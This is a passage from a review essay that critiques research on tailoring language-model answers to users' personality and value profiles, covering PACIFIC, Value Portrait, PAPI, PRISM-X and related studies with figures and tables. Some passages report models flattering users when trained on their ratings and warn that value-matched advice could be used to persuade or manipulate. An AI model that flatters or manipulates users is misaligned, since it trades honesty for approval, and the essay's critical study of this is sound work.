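These are real findings about models, but they don't show that extraverts want front-of-stage passes. Gemini wrote the pass into the data as what an extravert would want, and GPT-4o-mini checked that the preference matched the trait. Real extraverts' preferences could not affect the answer key. If only 40% of extraverted festival-goers wanted the pass, a model that recommended it to all of them would still be marked correct every time on PACIFIC.

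High accuracy on PACIFIC can't distinguish a trait that predicts preferences from one that language models merely associate with them. If the researchers had used star signs instead, Gemini could have drawn on stereotypes to write 1,200 items in which Leos want to be near the stage and Virgos want a reserved seat. Models would probably do better after reading five Leo preferences than after reading a mixture, and a retriever trained on star signs would help too. The paper describes its dataset and framework as the first to study the causal link between the Big Five and preferences, but it measures how well models apply the link built into the items Gemini wrote.

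The last row of the table shows this most clearly. In that condition, the prompt gave the user's trait directions and each answer's trait scores, but left out the question and the wording of the answers. Gemini still got 97.75% right, because choosing the "correct" answer required little more than matching two sets of labels. (The two smaller models did badly, and Llama did much worse than guessing.)

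Zhao and colleagues also ran their test on PrefEval, an older benchmark of 1,000 synthetic preferences that wasn't designed around personality. Accuracy rose from 67.5% with mixed preferences to 82.5% with trait-aligned ones. This is somewhat better evidence, because nobody wrote the answers to fit a trait. But the five preferences in a trait-aligned history didn't come from one person. The researchers had a model label the preferences, then grouped those with the same label. A test of the Big Five would have to establish whether real people's preferences group this way.

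PACIFIC also leaves out most of the requests for which personalisation is least useful, those where a large majority wants the same style of answer. Gemini had to write questions to which a generic answer would probably violate the user's preference. Even so, GPT-4o-mini chose the correct answer 50.5% of the time without any information about the user. PACIFIC takes Gemma's chance-level score as confirmation that the four answers are equally attractive, but GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the correct ones.

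The most useful result for developers may be that Gemma, when inferring traits from preferences, recognised the high end of every trait without error but got only 0–40% of the low ends right. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to avoid unflattering descriptions. A system with this bias might treat a reserved, disorganised user as sociable and organised, which would be a problem even if traits predicted preferences perfectly.

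### What the 15 annotators add

To check their items, Zhao and colleagues had fifteen annotators, including PhD students, engineers and data analysts, take a Big Five test and judge items that matched their own dominant traits.

First, the annotators picked the answer that best fitted the stated preference. They agreed with the key 78.22% of the time, which shows that most items make sense to readers. They agreed with one another even more often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86, which implies that two annotators gave the same answer about 90% of the time. If they had missed the keyed answer independently, they would have agreed with one another at most two-thirds of the time. They must often have chosen the same "wrong" answer, so some of their disagreement with the key is probably due to errors in the key.

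In the second check, which is more relevant to users, the annotators said whether they themselves preferred the correct answer to the other three, and they approved of it 91% of the time. This is the only figure in the paper about what people with a given trait want, and it suggests that Gemini's guesses were at least acceptable to people with that trait.

However, the researchers didn't give the same items to people at the other end of each trait. If 91% of introverts also preferred the front-of-stage pass, extraversion would be useless for choosing between the answers, whereas it would be very useful if only 20% did. The annotators had also read the stated preference, and asking whether a particular answer is the best may invite agreement. Researchers could test whether the links hold by hiding the stated preference, giving the items to people with high and low scores, and letting them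 choose freely among the four answers.

### Comparing written-in links with people's scores

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, starting with answers and then labelling them with values. They collected 104 requests from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. About 46 people rated each answer by how similar it was to their own thoughts. The 681 participants also completed the 21-portrait value questionnaire and the BFI-10. The researchers labelled an answer with a value only if participants' scores on that value correlated with their ratings of the answer above 0.3 or below −0.3.

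Han and colleagues had first tried having GPT-4o write each answer to express a chosen value, much as Gemini wrote PACIFIC's items around a trait. Only 11.25% of those answers matched their intended value. In the final dataset, where GPT-4o was given no target values, 10.6% of all answer-value pairs passed the threshold, so targeting a value was apparently little better than picking one at random. They also sampled two older datasets whose value labels came from annotators or language models, and found that only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels.

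The small samples may account for part of this. With 46 raters, a true correlation of 0.2 would exceed 0.3 only about a quarter of the time, so many labels could be right about the direction of a correlation that is too weak to detect. But correlations between traits and taste are typically 0.1 to 0.2, so a benchmark that treats them as certain will greatly overstate how well a score can predict taste.

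*Value Portrait* also provides some support for inventories. Of the 7,800 correlations between an answer's ratings and a value or trait, 836 passed the threshold, compared with roughly 330 expected by chance. People's scores are therefore related to how they react to AI-written text. However, the ratings measured agreement with what an answer said, and someone asking for advice may prefer an answer they wouldn't have thought of.

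Language models also tend to exaggerate how strongly psychological traits correlate. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire. The models then predicted each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. They reproduced the pattern of correlations very well but made them too strong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a real correlation of 0.20 would become about 0.28, and every other model tested also overstated the correlations.

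Liu and colleagues think the models were filtering out the noise in people's answers. If so, the stronger correlations might be closer to the true ones, but a developer has to work with users' noisy scores. The study compared questionnaires with one another, so it doesn't show how much models exaggerate links between traits and response preferences. It is still a reason to be cautious about any dataset in which a language model was used to determine what extraverts want.

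### PAPI and the prediction of questionnaire answers

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of real people's answers called PAPI. It covers 307,313 people who took Big Five questionnaires and 18,192 who took a test of three darker traits, such as narcissism. For the Big Five, a model receives one person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire and must predict their answers to a 300-item one. The score is the average distance between predicted and actual answers on a five-point scale. The paper's method, which adjusts a model's internal signals to suit each person, was off by an average of 0.72 to 0.98 points per item with Llama-3-8B.

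The answer key is therefore genuine, but it records how people describe themselves. A model could perfectly predict whether someone agrees that they "trust others" and still be unable to predict whether that person likes short answers. None of the dataset's 325,505 respondents judged an AI response, so it doesn't measure response preferences.

A small side experiment in the same paper did measure preferences. Evaluators completed the 120-item questionnaire, then judged answers to 300 general prompts. They preferred a model adjusted to their own scores 38% of the time and the original model 31% of the time, and the rest were ties. A model adjusted to the reverse of their scores won 29% of the time and lost 38%.

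This comparison includes a mismatched profile, which most tailoring experiments lack, and the results are in the direction that would be expected if inventories predict what people want. But if the percentages come from 300 judgments each, the seven-point lead over the original model could easily be chance (p is about 0.14), even before allowing for repeated judgments by the same people. The gap between the matched and reversed versions is stronger evidence that fit matters, though comparing against a reversed profile exaggerates the practical benefit.

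### Steering advice by a value profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also used data from real people, in their case for a system focused on advice. They started with 57-item value questionnaires from 959 people in a nationally representative American sample. From these they selected 152 profiles that differed most from one another, eight for each of the 19 values.

They then had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, about a dozen for each of 132 pairs of values. Each dilemma ends with an open question and has two short candidate answers, one for each side. Three models, one of which had also helped write the dilemmas, checked that the conflict was real and that the wording favored neither side. The candidate answers later served as training examples.

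In one dilemma, a photographer or writer (the text doesn't specify which) has won a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. Leaving would mean giving up medication runs for older neighbours and late-night bottle feeds for a sister's newborn twins. The paper describes a user who strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and control of resources, moderately prioritises dependability, and puts average weight on caring. The scores in the table are invented. User A's scores fit that description, and the second user has different priorities. Each product is the value's relevance to the request multiplied by the user's centred score.

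| Value | Relevance | A's score | A's product | B's score | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | +1.3 | **+1.3** | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Self-direction | 1 | +1.2 | **+1.2** | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Control of resources | 0.5 | +1.1 | +0.55 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Dependability | 1 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.1 | **+1.1** |
| Caring | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.5 | **+1.5** |
| Tradition | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |

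For user A, the system keeps achievement and self-direction. Control of resources matters more to A than dependability does, but it is only partly relevant to the request, so it drops to fourth place. For user B, the system keeps caring and dependability, and has the model give achievement and resources less priority. In the paper's example, the ordinary model and a version given only the user's demographics both recommended staying at home, while every version that used the value profile recommended the residency.

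To score an answer, another model rates how strongly the answer expresses each value, on a scale from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compute the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, which is 1 if the relevant values come in the same order in both and −1 if the order is reversed. Suppose an answer recommending the residency is rated 5 for achievement, 6 for self-direction, 3 for resources, 1 for dependability and 2 for caring. Its correlation with A's profile is 0.8. An answer recommending that A stay home, rated 2, 3, 1, 5 and 6 on the same values, has a correlation of −0.7.

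The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's averages over more than 20,000 answers for each personalised version. The last column shows how a model rated the answers' reasoning.

| Version | Agreement with profile | Reasoning, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
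| Selected values, plus steering of internal signals | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Some improvement was almost certain, since a model told to favour achievement should give advice that favours it. It is more informative that two well-chosen values worked better than the full profile. This was also true with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where agreement was 0.354 with selected values and 0.214 with all 19. The gains also depended on the user. People who cared most about power, status or achievement got the weakest match, probably because models tend to give helpful, cautious advice by default. The 152 profiles over-represent unusual priorities by design, so the averages may not apply to typical users.

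Human readers noticed a much smaller change. In one study, 51 people rated how strongly answers emphasised particular values. Prompting with selected values raised the ratings of those values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale (p = 0.031). Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the prompt worked as intended, but the effect was small. The study didn't include the two stronger methods, so readers might see a larger difference with those.

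Another analysis estimates how often such a system would apply. A model classified 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labeled 92 as requests for personal advice and found a conflict between values in 23 of those. That is 25% of advice requests, with a 95% range from 17% to 35%, but only about one in 430 of all requests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider this estimate conservative, because conflicts can also come up later in a conversation or in requests for practical help. Even if conflicts were ten times as common, value profiles would be irrelevant to most chatbot requests.

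### Matching a profile and being preferred

Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict users' choices. An answer matches a profile if it weighs the relevant values as the user did in the questionnaire, but the user may still prefer another answer. User A, for example, may value achievement above all and still find the advice to take the residency glib, because they wrote to the chatbot out of worry about their neighbours. In Park and colleagues' study, the most popular advisor gave reasons that fitted the user's values but recommended the decision that did not fit them.

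Users might well prefer a less personalised answer if they care more about sound reasoning than a close match to their profile. The version with the highest agreement scored lower on reasoning than the ordinary model, by about 0.6 points in the model judge's ratings and 0.2 in human readers' ratings. The researchers could have tested this preference in the human studies with little extra work, by asking participants how much they wanted each answer. Participants had completed the value questionnaire and were already reading both ordinary and personalised answers.

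There are still good reasons to pursue a match. One is that people's preferences depend on more than the quality of the advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a conflict, and a system trained on such ratings would learn to flatter. Flattery doesn't improve a reply's match to a value profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh make a related point about measurement, which is that users' judgments of whether an answer reflects their values also depend on the answer's other qualities.

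Advice on a real dilemma also has to prioritize some value, and a model without a profile of the user follows its own defaults. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsteered models tended to favor self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. A user who puts security first could reasonably object to that, whether or not they would notice it when comparing two answers.

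Social media offers a parallel. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments in which 141 and 250 people set weights for the Schwartz values they wanted their feeds to reflect. The resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement (what people click on and respond to). If people endorse one feed on reflection but engage more with another, predicting their behaviour isn't the only reasonable goal for a system. The comparison with AI responses isn't exact, because a click is a weaker sign of what someone wants than a considered choice between two answers.

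A profile is an imperfect standard too, because someone who changes their mind while thinking through a dilemma may want advice that fits their new view. A user may also want to hear an opposing view, and Liscio and colleagues consider it legitimate for a model to voice a contrasting value. However, *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that the shift in people's reported values had disappeared by the next task. This could justify relying on a profile measured beforehand, which the conversation can't influence.

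A model may match a profile in one answer but not throughout a conversation. Liscio and colleagues steered models toward one of two opposing values over ten turns, while another model played a user who pushed in the same or the opposite direction. When the steering and the user conflicted, the model usually followed whichever was closer to its default, and effects that looked successful at first often faded or reversed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored only single answers, so their agreement figures may overstate how well a model would follow the profile in a longer conversation.

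Advice that fits someone's values is likely to persuade them more. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a company or campaign could use the same method to influence people, and that no change to the method can prevent this. They recommend asking for consent that users can withdraw, and telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values.

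## Traits compared with other information about the user

A benchmark built from psychological profiles usually gives a model the profile and little else. A chatbot in everyday use has the user's request, often has a record of their past choices, and can ask them what they want. An inventory is useful only if it improves on the predictions a system could make from this other information. That improvement, called incremental validity, can be much smaller than the correlation between a trait and users' preferences suggests.

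Suppose a preference for short answers correlates 0.2 with a trait and 0.4 with people's replies to a direct question about length. Alone, the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the preference, and the replies account for 16%. If the trait and the replies correlate 0.3 with each other, the two together account for 16.7%, so the trait adds 0.7 percentage points. If they correlate 0.5, the trait adds nothing.

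The natural test is to use only the request and responses to predict choices the system hasn't seen, then add demographics, stated wishes, past choices and trait scores in turn. The order matters because when two sources contain the same information, the one added first gets credit for it. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which concerns how people judge texts in general, notes that some earlier studies found demographics useful without checking whether knowing which person was judging would work as well. Trait scores should go in last, since a questionnaire takes users more time than a single question about length, and past choices take no extra time.

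### Most of the test, without the traits

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran much of this test on PRISM, with data from 1,309 people who each had at least four conversations. Their baseline model used features such as length, formatting and relevance to the request, plus which language model wrote each answer, to predict which of two answers a person had rated higher. It was right 65.8% of the time. They then added each kind of personal information separately.

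| Added to the baseline | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Importance ratings, linked to features of the text | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Importance ratings, linked to how others saw each model | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Wishes in the person's own words | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
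| Taste for text features, learned from past ratings | −0.02 | No detectable change |
| Taste for particular models, learned from past ratings | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible model | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The most useful kinds of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. Improving the model used for everyone raised it by over eight times as much. Adding demographics made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns among the people in its training data.

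People did differ in how much they favored longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimate that being one standard deviation longer than its rivals raised an answer's rating by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and that this effect had a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the effect is normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. A trait that correlated 0.3 with the effect would be little help in identifying them. Even people two standard deviations below average on that trait would have an expected effect of about 0.13, so the longer answer would still be the better guess for them.

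These figures may not apply to today's chatbots. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep answers to about 50 words, and at that length an extra sentence may well help almost anyone. People choosing between a 300-word answer and a 900-word one might be more evenly divided, and then individual differences would affect more choices.

### Demographics

Differences between demographic groups can look large when researchers compare rankings instead of predicting choices. Wang and colleagues ranked models separately for participants grouped by gender, country and other characteristics, as well as by empathy. Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American participants, but only 26 participants were American, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

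Women in the study scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on affective empathy, so a difference in taste between high- and low-empathy groups could partly reflect gender. Wang and colleagues recorded empathy and gender for the same people but analysed them separately, so it is unclear whether empathy improves predictions once gender is known. The two are fairly weakly correlated (about 0.2), so empathy could still improve predictions if the differences in ranking are real.

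In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used software to score each answer in PRISM for qualities such as reasoning, compassion and personal storytelling. They then tested whether the link between each quality and people's ratings varied with age, gender, ethnicity and how much people wanted AI to reflect their values.

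There were few demographic differences. People under 45 gave lower ratings than older people to toxic answers and to answers containing personal stories. Both qualities lowered ratings across the whole sample, so the two age groups may dislike the same answers to different degrees. Whether people said they wanted AI to reflect their values made more difference. Those who did put less weight on reasoning and nuance than others, and more on curiosity, such as asking follow-up questions.

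### Stated wishes

Before talking to any model, PRISM participants said how important qualities such as creativity were to them. Their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing responses. Chen and colleagues show that the size of such a gap depends partly on how researchers measure the qualities.

The researchers first measured each quality from the text, for instance by counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. People who said a quality was important gave these measures hardly any more weight than others did. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people gave higher ratings to models that others thought strong on the qualities the rater cared about. But the effect was only about 0.9 points on the 100-point scale for each standard deviation in both the priority and the model's reputation,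 too little to improve predictions of which answer a person would prefer.

Requests about something concrete, such as length, were more useful. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals got 5.6 more points. The researchers estimate that this advantage would fall by 6.2 points for someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, so they would slightly prefer the shorter one. This is an extrapolation, because the software that coded the feedback found any such request from only 7% of participants, though it missed many indirect ones. Participants' relative priorities among the seven general qualities didn't detectably predict how much they valued length.

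If general wishes about AI answers, such as "It is important that an AI is factual", are poor predictors of the features people reward, inventory items are probably worse ones. A personality item such as "Extraverted, enthusiastic" describes the person and doesn't concern AI answers at all.

Stated wishes also seem to last. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them what they had originally written about how an AI should behave. Of these participants, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though people may readily agree with their own words. When offered the chance to edit what they had written, fewer than half did, and most changes were small.

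### Past choices

Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and researchers now build reward models for individual users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates preferences shared across the population from those particular to each user, and predicts choices more accurately than an earlier method without that separation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to reason about a user's past choices and write a persona from them. Both methods learn directly from preferences among responses, so they don't need a link between traits and preferences.

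Some of this work uses simulated preferences rather than real people's choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) had GPT-4o role-play 1,500 PRISM participants from their profiles, producing about 110,000 preference judgments. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared such role-play with the real participants. Even with each person's demographics, their own descriptions of their values and wishes, and their conversations with four models, GPT-4o identified their favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

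PRISM-X is also the strongest test of whether past choices help with real users. Each participant put the same opening request to four versions of the language model Llama, without knowing which was which:

| Version | Chosen as the best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, with an adjustment learned from the participant's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
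| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings. These shares imply that if only the first two versions were compared, the one adjusted to the individual would win about 53% of the time. The difference was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.054). After full conversations, participants rated the individual version 1.5 points higher out of 100, a small but significant difference.

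The written description contained demographics, either alone or with a summary of the person's wishes and past choices. It made answers less popular than the ordinary model's, largely because they were shorter. Adding trait scores to a prompt could have a similar side effect. Learning from ratings has a different drawback, as both trained versions flattered users more than the others did.

A simpler way to use past choices is to rank whole models for each user and send that user's requests to the highest-ranked one. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated individual rankings, which agreed much less with the overall ranking under Bradley-Terry than under Elo. They suggest that Bradley-Terry captures personal tastes that Elo averages out.

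Noise could produce the same contrast, because a typical user saw each model only about six times. Bradley-Terry can give an extreme score to a model that happened to win or lose every time. Elo starts every model at the same score and changes that score by at most 32 points per vote, so a lucky run matters less. Researchers could separate taste from luck by splitting each user's votes in two and checking whether both halves rank the models alike. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on PRISM participants' tastes for text features and found an average correlation of only 0.02 between the two halves.

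Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's model scores from the topics and writing style of their requests. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with giving everyone the average scores. The approach looks promising because a system can get this information without asking users anything. The gains would probably be smaller for new users, though, because the researchers tested only 18 users and chose the design of their networks by how well it worked on those same users.

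### Answers that use a person's memories

Knowing a lot about a user doesn't guarantee an answer they like better. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the source of the three-day repeat test, used their own ChatGPT accounts to build a profile of themselves, which they could edit, and added recent events from their lives. For each of a participant's past requests, the researchers retrieved nine entries from this profile. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with these memories and one without. The instructions for using the memories varied:

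| Use memories... | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the ordinary instruction in the middle row, memories gave no advantage, and pushing the model to use more of them produced worse results. Results under the ordinary instruction also varied by model. Participants preferred Claude's answers with memories (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini's answers without them (59.5% to 30.7%). In everyday use, the two answers would often be more alike than in these screened pairs.

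Participants could correct their profiles, so false information is unlikely to explain much of this. The models probably often used true information where it didn't help. A system with accurate trait scores could make the same mistake, for example by reassuring an anxious user who only wants a train time.

The researchers then trained a model to predict which answer people would choose, using the 291 comparisons in which someone had called one answer "much better". It was right 72.8% of the time for people it hadn't seen in training. Always picking the answer without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time when it judged the answers directly, and 59.6% when it also had written criteria.

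The model predicted reactions to personalised answers, but it applied the same weights to everybody, so it learned when personal information helps people in general, not what any individual prefers. The strongest signs that people would prefer the answer with memories were that this answer had more headings and was longer. General features like these alone gave 67.0% accuracy. Adding three measures of how the answer used the memories, such as whether they were relevant to the request, raised accuracy to 72.8%, or about 17 more correct predictions.

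When GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders, it chose the answer with memories 67.2% of the time, while participants chose it 45.0% of the time. A researcher or developer who used such a judge to evaluate trait-based answers could conclude that tailoring works when users would disagree.

### The best case for inventories

No study appears to have tested whether adding Big Five or Schwartz scores to demographics, stated wishes and past choices improves predictions of which AI responses people choose. The strongest case for using traits is still the cold start, when a system has little or no record of a user's choices. A rough calculation shows how much of that history a trait score might replace.

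Chen and colleagues simulated how well PRISM could reveal each person's preference for response length. Estimates from two halves of a person's conversations, about three in each half, had a correlation of only 0.044. A system would need about 65 conversations per person to reach a reliability of 0.5, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. The table shows how many conversations would be as informative as a trait score, for different correlations between the score and a person's true preference.

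| Trait's correlation with true taste | Equivalent number of conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 12 |

A trait score could therefore stay useful for longer than it did in the Facebook test of recommendations. But PRISM participants had a median of six conversations, and learning their tastes for text features from those conversations didn't improve predictions of their choices. A trait score as informative as six conversations would probably also add little, at least for answers as short as PRISM's.

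New users can also say what they want. Asking one question about length is quicker than asking ten about personality, and the answer is more likely to predict which length they choose. Zhao and colleagues make a better argument for traits, which is that they might help predict preferences a user has never stated, such as how someone who has only asked for short answers wants to hear bad news.

Users can also read and correct a personality profile, unlike the numbers inside an individual reward model. But written wishes, the personas in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* and the memory profiles are readable too. PRISM-X participants also rated psychological characteristics among the least acceptable bases for personalisation, and stated preferences and ratings of answers as the most acceptable. The survey treated psychological characteristics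 as something a system infers, so people might object less to a questionnaire they had chosen to fill in. Even then, a score is harder to correct than a sentence. A user who sees "prefers short answers" knows what will happen if they delete it, but one who changes their agreeableness from 3.5 to 4 can't easily tell how the answers will change.
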